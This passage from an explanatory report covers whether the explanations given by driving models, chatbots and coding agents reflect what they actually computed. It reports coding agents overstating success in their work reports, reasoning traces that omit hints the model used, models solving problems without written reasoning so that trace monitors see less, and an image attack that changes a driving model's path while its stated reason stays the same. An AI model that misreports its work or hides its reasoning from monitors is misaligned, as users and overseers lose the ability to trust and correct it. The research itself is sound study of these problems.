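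They also reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a car that had drifted left appeared to have drifted right. The model's plan switched sides to match, but in every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still correctly described the original direction.

Manalu and colleagues argue that comparing differently trained models, as this study did, cannot show whether one fixed model uses its reasoning in a given scene. However, Song and colleagues did test this by replacing the decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This is good evidence that the reasoning had little effect, though a driving score is a less sensitive measure than displacement, since a path can shift noticeably and still score well.

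A benchmark on which a model can score over 92 without seeing the road is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of reasoning. For most three-second stretches of driving, continuing the current motion is nearly right. Reasoning would matter most in the rare scenes where continuing is badly wrong, such as when a child steps out from behind a van.

The hypothesis does not seem to hold for all current training. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not connect the reasoning to the plan, but they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, none of which requires the path to follow the text. Alpamayo-1.5's training did include a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the path, according to Chembu and colleagues. In both Manalu's and Nguyen's experiments, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded to the meaning of its reasons more consistently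 than Alpamayo-R1's did. The extra training is a likely explanation, although Nguyen and colleagues note that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

In *DriveMA* (2026), rewarding consistency increased the share of paths that matched the stated manoeuvre from 88.5 to 98.8 per cent. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model can state a reason perfectly consistent with its path without using that reason to compute the path. When they compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, the paths had often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or got worse. Unless the design forces the path to obey the stated facts, only intervening on the text can show whether a consistent reason influenced the path.

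### One reason, many paths

A short stated reason leaves out most of what a planned path contains. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Alpamayo-1.5's outputs for 1,181 ordinary driving clips and found only 258 different reasons. The most common one, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, where the planned paths ranged from 10 to 208 metres long.

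The researchers then gave the reasons alone to another language model and asked it to predict whether the car would stop. It was right for 84.3 per cent of the clips, but predicting "no stop" every time would have been right for 75.5 per cent. For 36.9 per cent of the clips, the same reason also appeared in another clip with the opposite outcome. By Degani and Heymann's standard, such a display is inadequate for an operator who has to know whether the car will stop, even if the display is faithful.

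Feng and colleagues also showed that someone can exploit this gap. With full access to the model's internals, they calculated small changes to the camera images that altered the path but not the text. In about half of the scenes with labelled obstacles, the model planned a collision it had previously avoided and gave the same reason word for word. They traced the problem to the numbers that the language model and the action expert share. When they changed those numbers directly, a change chosen to affect the path moved the path more than 40 times as far as an equally large change chosen to affect the words.

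An attack of this kind shows that a model's action can change while its stated reason stays the same, but not how often this happens in ordinary driving. *Lost in Fog* (2026) offers some evidence from less contrived disturbances. It reports the effects of eight ways of degrading Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs, applied to 1,996 clips. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. A severe disturbance would probably alter both the reason and the path, so this doesn't show that the reason controlled the path. A changed reason is still a useful warning, but an unchanged one offers little assurance because the path can still shift by more than the width of a lane.

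A mismatch between the reason and the path can also be a sign that the path is unsafe. Among the 100 sound reasons that Yu and colleagues examined, 26 didn't match the path, and 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Their best automatic monitor, which compared each reason with the path and the lane layout, flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths. It also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe paths, enough that a driver would soon start to ignore them.

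## Displays that read a network's internal activity

When a driving model writes a reason for its action, the reader has to rely on the model's own account. A probe avoids this by reading the network's internal numbers directly. Engineers mostly use probes for testing, as Elluswamy describes at Tesla, but a user's screen can also show a probe's output as a gauge.

### A dashboard for a chatbot

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a set of such gauges that shows, beside an ordinary chat window, what a chatbot has inferred about its user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old.

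To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they had language models play the users and generate 13,900 conversations. They then ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 internal numbers that each layer of the chatbot produced at the last word.

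A probe multiplies each number *x* by a weight *θ*, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

*s* = *θ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *θ*<sub>5120</sub>*x*<sub>5120</sub>, *p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

Training adjusts the probe's weights until *p* is close to 1 for, say, older adults and close to 0 for everyone else. If *s* is 2, *p* is 0.88, and the gauge for "older adult" reads 88 per cent. This is the probe's confidence, although the dashboard presents it as the chatbot's. It measures how closely the chatbot's activity resembles its activity in the role-played conversations with older adults.

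The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on role-played conversations held back from training. They did worse with 19 real people, mostly students and researchers, who asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the gauges for age, gender and education matched the participants' own descriptions 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. The researchers had told the language models to make each role-played conversation reflect the user's gender, which probably made gender more obvious than it is in real chats.

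These figures compare the gauge's readings with the actual person, so they measure accuracy rather than faithfulness to the chatbot's internal state. One man saw the gauge identify him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The reading was wrong, but it seemed to show how the chatbot had classified him, which explained the recommendations. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of error several times.

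### Changing what the chatbot assumes

Users could also correct a gauge by pinning it to a value. Pinning adds a fixed set of numbers to the chatbot's activity in ten of its layers, which pushes that activity in the direction associated with, for example, male users. Many participants used this to see what the chatbot would tell somebody else. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and, after setting socioeconomic status to low, got one for eight days. Three got more detailed answers after setting gender to male. In the researchers' own trial, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii but said there were none after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

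To test the controls, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait and had the chatbot answer each one under two opposite settings. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings, which guessing would get right about half the time. They tried pushing the chatbot's internal activity in the directions found by the gauges' own probes, and in directions from a second set of probes, trained at the end of the user's message instead of after the added sentence.

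| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge probes: traits read correctly | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: traits read correctly | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Gauge probes: answers matched to setting | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: answers matched to setting | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that read a trait best were worse at changing the chatbot's behaviour, so TalkTuner uses them for its gauges and a different set for its controls. If a user pins a value and the answer changes, that shows the control works but is only indirect evidence about the gauge. The added sentence, which prompts the chatbot to complete a statement about the user's gender, may explain the difference between the probes. What the chatbot computes to complete that statement may differ slightly from what it uses when someone asks about clothes.

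Participants liked the dashboard and rated their desire to see the chatbot's model of them at 6.11 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the gauges described them correctly.

### An accurate gauge with no influence

A language model learns from all kinds of text, so a probe can easily find facts in its activity that the model is not using for its current task.

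Suppose a chatbot's activity contains two numbers between 0 and 1. *h*₁ measures how brief the user's message is, and *h*₂ measures how old the user seems. The chatbot gives a short answer whenever *h*₁ is above 0.5, and *h*₂ has no effect. Half of its 1,000 users are older adults. Among the older users, 80 per cent write brief messages, compared with 20 per cent of the younger users. A probe that reads age from *h*₂ is right for 96 per cent of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to message length.

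| Gauge reading | Users | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 | 388 (78%) |
| Younger | 500 | 112 (22%) |

If a tester reverses *h*₂ for all 1,000 users, every gauge flips but no answer changes. The age shown on the gauge therefore doesn't cause the chatbot to shorten its answers, although anyone watching the gauge would conclude that it does. The gauge predicts the length of the answer fairly well only because older users usually type short messages, so it will mislead an older user who types a long one.

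### Testing the probe, then the network

A probe with more weights than training examples can also, in principle, learn by itself to match almost any set of labels, even random ones. TalkTuner's probes had 5,120 weights each and at most 3,600 training conversations per trait. Testing a probe on new conversations exposes simple memorizing, but not if the same words or topics appear in both the training and test conversations.

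In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own learning. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The tester gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. The tester then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The network cannot have learned them, so any success comes from the probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 70 on random ones is better evidence about the network than one that scores 97 and 92. To apply this check to TalkTuner, a tester could assign a random age group to each conversation topic.

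The selectivity score, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones, has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task mostly rewards memorizing, because a word like "love" always has the same label there, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

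Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

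The age probe in the example above would easily pass a control task, because the chatbot's activity contains the user's age. Finding out whether the chatbot uses that information requires a different test, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed a property from a language model's internal activity and checked whether the model's predictions changed. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete whatever it relies on, and repeat until a new probe can do no better than guess. Deleting anything may do some damage, so the tester should also delete an equal amount at random for comparison. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's high accuracy did not mean that the model used the information for its predictions.

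Pinning gender to male shows that the chatbot responds when someone forces the value. Removing gender would show that the chatbot had been relying on it if men and women who ask the same thing then began to get similar advice. If the advice still differed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot may never have used gender or may have kept a copy of it that a linear probe cannot read.

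### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A car could lay one over its camera picture to show what it was responding to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, and the researchers compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any training.

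They also trained networks on random labels, so that the networks could only guess. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, and only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks. Later researchers adopted the checks, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a newer image model's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight something that did not affect the decision.

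### Translating internal activity into text

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for, and TalkTuner's designers chose four traits. More recent methods use a second language model to describe the network's activity in words. With *LatentQA*, for instance, researchers can ask open-ended questions about that activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity without being given a question. The work was done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the numbers that make up this activity at a single point in a text and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. Another copy, the reconstructor, estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the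 pair for a close match. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means perfect recovery, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's researchers have used the descriptions to find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test produced signs that Claude had registered it was being tested, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

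However, the training rewards a description for being sufficient to recover the numbers, even if it is false or explains nothing about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes this sufficiency from truth.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from one verbalizer's descriptions and changed each to a false alternative. Only about 2 per cent of these changes made the reconstruction of the network's activity noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases in which the activity was known to contain a topic. In small models trained on invented facts, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements that were of little use to another reconstructor trained separately.

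*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with the text the model had been processing. In all four verbalizers Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims. For example, where the text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included "Kristopher Ellis" among other names. However, a second language model, given only the descriptions, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. The descriptions evidently convey the general subject well but the details badly, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found. The 75 per cent figure may overstate the errors a little, since a model can infer something that its text does not support. The useful claim that a user was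 Russian, for instance, would have failed this test.

A description can also come from the reading model's own knowledge instead of the activity it reads. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A language model that saw only the original text did as well on average as the better method. The researchers then taught the reading model facts about invented people and had it interpret the activity of a model that had never learned them. It still gave the right facts in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, and those facts must have come from its own training. Tesla's display decoder could also be drawing on its training when it fills in the far side of a van.

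Lek and colleagues limited the growth in unsupported claims by changing the training reward, and the descriptions stayed useful. Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, so that a tester could check the description against the probe's output.

Anthropic used its autoencoders to examine two Claude models before release, but in May 2026 it considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. The need for monitors that read internal activity has grown since then. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a new Claude model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's researchers still read the autoencoders' descriptions for general themes rather than single claims,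 and try to use other methods to confirm what they find. The error rates above support that caution and are an even stronger reason not to show single descriptions to ordinary users, who cannot investigate further as Anthropic's researchers did with the Russian answers.

### What an edit adds, and where it can mislead

Researchers can also test text descriptions causally. When Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description indicated that Claude planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activity. Claude's line then often ended in "mouse" or "house". This is much better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that the activity behind the description can affect what Claude writes.

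The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An edit may put a network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

This can produce a false result in the chatbot with two internal numbers. Suppose its age probe also gives a small weight to *h*₁, since brief messages are a clue to age, so that the probe's direction is 0.2 for *h*₁ and 1 for *h*₂. A younger user has written a long message, so *h*₁ is 0.3 and *h*₂ is 0.1. A tester pushes the activity two steps in the probe's direction, which raises *h*₁ to 0.7 and *h*₂ to 2.1. The chatbot now gives a short answer because *h*₁ has risen, but the tester wrongly concludes that it treats older people differently. The push also raised *h*₂ to more than twice the highest value that any real user produces.

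TalkTuner's controls carry the same risk. Chen and colleagues chose which layers to change and how strongly to push them by trying settings on a few questions. Those trials showed that the settings worked, but not that real conversations ever produce such activity. A safer edit copies a value from another real conversation. In the example, the tester would replace *h*₂ with 0.9, the value from an older user's conversation, and leave *h*₁ alone, and the answer would stay long. Even then, the network may never have produced that combination of values.

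Testers can also compare the edit with a random edit of the same size, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in another experiment, and try a range of strengths. If the chatbot's answers change only when the edit pushes values far beyond those found in real conversations, the test shows that the trait can affect its answers, but not that it does so for real users.

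## Whether the reasoning shown by chatbots and agents is what they acted on

Most chatbot users see the text a model writes but never a probe's reading or a description of the network's internal activity. Many chatbots now write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer or action. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, also write a report when they finish.

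A reasoning trace can be part of what controls a model's actions, unlike a dashboard gauge, which only displays a reading. The model writes the trace piece by piece, and each new piece depends on what is already there. If it writes down a remainder of 147 on one line of a calculation, it can use that number on the next. But the model also carries forward internal numbers that it never writes down. A trace can therefore leave out something that decided the answer, or include steps that had no effect on it.

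More can change before anything reaches the user:

| Layer | What produces it | What can be lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | The network's arithmetic | Nothing, since this is the computation itself |
| Raw reasoning trace | The model, as it works | Influences that never became words are missing, and some stated reasons may have had no effect |
| Summary of the trace | Usually another model | Doubts and abandoned attempts can disappear, and the other model can misstate a reason |
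| Final answer or report | The model that did the work | Actions can be missing, misdescribed or credited with results they did not have |

### What users see in 2026

Chatbots and agents rarely show their raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers that covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, any reasoning text developers receive is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On the newer models, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it, although they pay for the hidden text either way.

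OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text and gives developers a count of its tokens. Developers can request a summary, but they don't always receive one. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary* describes missing summaries as expected behaviour for the older o3 models under some conditions, particularly when the model could use tools. A model may therefore have reasoned even if its reasoning panel is empty. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a Google developer console that shows a model's thinking beside its response.

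Anthropic hides the traces to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting exact traces as a safety measure against people who would use them to copy a model's abilities. But hiding the traces leaves users with no way to check the summaries.

According to Anthropic, the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary. The summary therefore can't influence the answer, just as the picture from Tesla's display decoder can't steer the car. Suppose a raw trace includes "I can't open the sales file, so I'll assume last year's figures", and the summary reads "Estimated sales from available figures". The summary is true, but it omits the fact that would have made the user check the answer.

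Hardly anyone outside the companies has measured how often this happens. In one of the few comparisons, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries, and that one summary of a solution covered only the answer's formatting, not the mathematics. The length ratio is little evidence about faithfulness, since a summary is supposed to be shorter. It would be more useful to measure how often a summary keeps the fact that changed the answer.

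### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Researchers have studied the step from internal activity to raw trace much more thoroughly. The usual tests go back to two 2023 papers, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. Miles Turpin and colleagues added potentially biasing hints to questions, such as a suggestion that a wrong option was correct. The models' answers shifted, but their stated reasoning did not mention the hints. Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead edited or removed the reasoning, much as Manalu and colleagues later did with driving models, and checked whether the answer changed.

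In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in questions for reasoning models and counted how often a model that used a hint said so. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions, first without a hint and then with one. The model switches to the hinted answer on 80 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning trace on 24 of those. The disclosure rate is 24 out of 80, or 30 per cent. The other 120 questions don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them. A careful tester also repeats the questions without the hint, because some of the 80 answers might have changed by chance.

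Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran more than 9,000 tests with hints on 11 models and found that the models systematically underreported the hints. Models trained to reason at length may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. But that study used only hints about what the user believed, on a single multiple-choice test, and all three models are now old.

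Even without a hint, much of a trace can be unnecessary for the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 examples of an easy task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and found that only about 14 per cent of the written steps were necessary. When told to explain why each step was needed, the model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the necessary share rose by only about one percentage point. A user who asks a chatbot to justify its reasoning more carefully may get a longer trace that is still mostly unnecessary.

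### Is a trace that leaves something out unfaithful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, can mislead people about how a model reached its answer. They consider a trace neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of the model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network's computation involves so many numbers that any account of it in words has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava applied other faithfulness tests to traces that had failed the hint test on multi-step questions, and in some models more than half of those traces passed. Models also mentioned the hints much more often when they had more computing power, so some omissions may not be a fixed feature of the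 models.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of a trace false. Whether the omission matters depends on what the user needs to know, as it did with Degani and Heymann's autopilot displays. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a contract is safe to sign and adds that their lawyer thinks it is. The chatbot agrees and cites three clauses. If all three clauses affected the answer, the trace is partly faithful. But if the chatbot would have advised against signing had the user not mentioned the lawyer, the trace leaves out what the user most needed to know, because they may take the answer for an independent second opinion.

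Another good argument for relying on traces is that hard problems may force a model to write its steps down. If it can't solve a problem without a trace, the trace must contribute to the solution. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two questions that this argument tends to conflate: what steps a model took, and why it gave a particular answer. An agent choosing between thirty suppliers might need to write out the arithmetic to compare their prices. If it shortlisted one firm because the buyer mentioned a friend who works there, every sum in the trace could be correct and necessary without revealing that reason.

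Some researchers only need traces to help them catch bad behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider reading traces a promising safety method, though it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change. Their position is compatible with that of Barez and colleagues, since an incomplete trace can still contain a plan to do something harmful. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, is an author of both papers. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, which doesn't require proof that the trace is faithful. They report that monitoring traces has been effective at detecting misbehaviour.

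An experiment could settle much of the remaining disagreement. One group of readers would see a question, a model's answer and its reasoning trace, and another would see only the question and answer. Both would predict what the model will answer after a stated change, such as removing the remark about the lawyer. If the trace didn't improve readers' predictions, that would support Barez and colleagues. If it did, especially on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, that would support their critics. The researchers would also have to edit the traces, as Lanham and colleagues did, to find out whether the model's answers depended on them.

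### Models that need to write less down

The argument from hard problems is weakening as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates, but the gap is too large to be explained by their imprecision. In the previous section's terms, more of the control state can now stay in the internal activity.

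OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. It found that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, were better at reasoning without a written trace. So were models with some changes of architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. This is a problem for developers, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals.

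OpenAI also studied controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning trace contains. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its trace on request may also be unable to hide things in it. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following such instructions. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at it.

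Both measurements concern what models can do. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can shape its trace when told to may never do so otherwise. OpenAI calls the measurements imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report on its tests, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

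Training may also be able to make reasoning traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a late stage of training that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models whose traces had deliberately been made less useful, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in other models. However, a model can earn this reward even if its trace predicts the answer without affecting it. More encouragingly, Bakker and Anwar report that the traces also became more relevant to the final answers.

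### Comparing agents' reports with their logs

An agent's report on its work is easier to check than its reasons, because its commands and their results are usually on record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents and compared each with the record of the work before it. In 162 reports, or 37 per cent, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

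Yang and colleagues also categorized the mistakes in 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
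| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a guess about why some audio was silent as the established cause |
| Work credited to the wrong source, place or version | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for the older version |

These shares probably overrepresent mistakes that users can notice, since every case began with a user's objection. Most of the agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and sent the result somewhere. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, its report showed only that a command had gone out. The user needed to know whether the changes had arrived, and learned that they hadn't because the original request for changes still showed conflicts.

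Yang and colleagues call all such claims unfaithful, but a claim can contradict the log and still reflect the control state. If the agent would have started its next task as though the changes had arrived, "Done" was a faithful report of a mistake, like the map on the Royal Majesty. An agent that had registered the failure and reported success anyway would be a more serious problem. Comparing the report with the log reveals the error in both cases but doesn't always show which one occurred.

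After a user objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6).

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, found a similar problem. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working agent, the modified agent's claims about its work contradicted its logs or output at least once. Nine of the builders' own reports were also unsupported, and in all nine the builder claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program worked on two test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents' reports of failure are more reliable than their reports of success.

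Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks a report into claims and looks for evidence of each one in the agent's records. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of those it flagged were unfaithful. The detector can establish from a log that an agent never ran a test. It would have much more trouble checking a claim about why the agent skipped the test, because the log records commands and results but not the computation that led to the commands.

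## What displays do to operators' judgement

Software can check a coding agent's report against its log, but most people looking at a display have no log and must decide immediately how much to believe it. The display can affect how much they trust the machine, where they look, how well they predict its next action and whether they notice its mistakes. Improving one of these can worsen another, so an experiment that measures only trust shows little about whether a display makes anyone safer.

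### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. The operator might have no display, one that is merely persuasive, or one that helps to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
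|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 | 6 | 86 |

With no display, the operator accepts 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong advice. The persuasive display raises both rates to 90 per cent. Decisions improve because most of the advice is right, but the operator catches two of the 20 mistakes instead of six, and would have done better still by accepting everything. The operator outperforms the system only with the informative display.

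In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users with more trust accepted more wrong advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), and users with less trust rejected more correct advice (0.74 to 0.90). These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, which hide much of the variation between people. Still, they suggest that a display can do harm by raising or lowering trust too much.

### What the Army's transparency model takes for granted

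*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a widely used three-level model of what an autonomous machine should show its operator. The first level covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it is working under, and the third covers its predictions, including how uncertain they are. A robot vehicle might show that it plans to take the northern road, that the southern road is too steep for it, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 12 minutes. An operator in a hurry may need only the plan and the prediction.

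The model is meant to produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect more transparency to produce more trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust the machine less.

All of this assumes that the reasoning on the screen is what led to the machine's action. That is a fair assumption for planning software whose designers can look up the constraint that ruled out a road. But a driving model that writes text could easily fill all three levels with a plan, a reason and a forecast, even if the reason had no effect on its path. Operators would then be basing their trust on the quality of the writing, and the three-level model includes no step that would reveal this.

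Evidence for the model is also patchy. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the experiments and found that performance sometimes improved as predicted, but the effects on workload and awareness were mostly weak or absent. Researchers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, which makes the results hard to combine.

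### Accepting wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the most careful test of whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits only where the AI alone did better than both people alone and the two together. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have raised the team's score, as the persuasive display does in the example above.

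Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

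On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and adding highlights left them at 88 per cent. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by a human expert made no significant difference.

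The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that few drivers or chatbot users get so quickly. Both may have led participants to rely on the AI less.

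Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was relatively unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Reasoning traces seem to have the same effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested traces, summaries of traces and after-the-fact explanations on people who could not check the answers. It calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

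### Empty and false explanations

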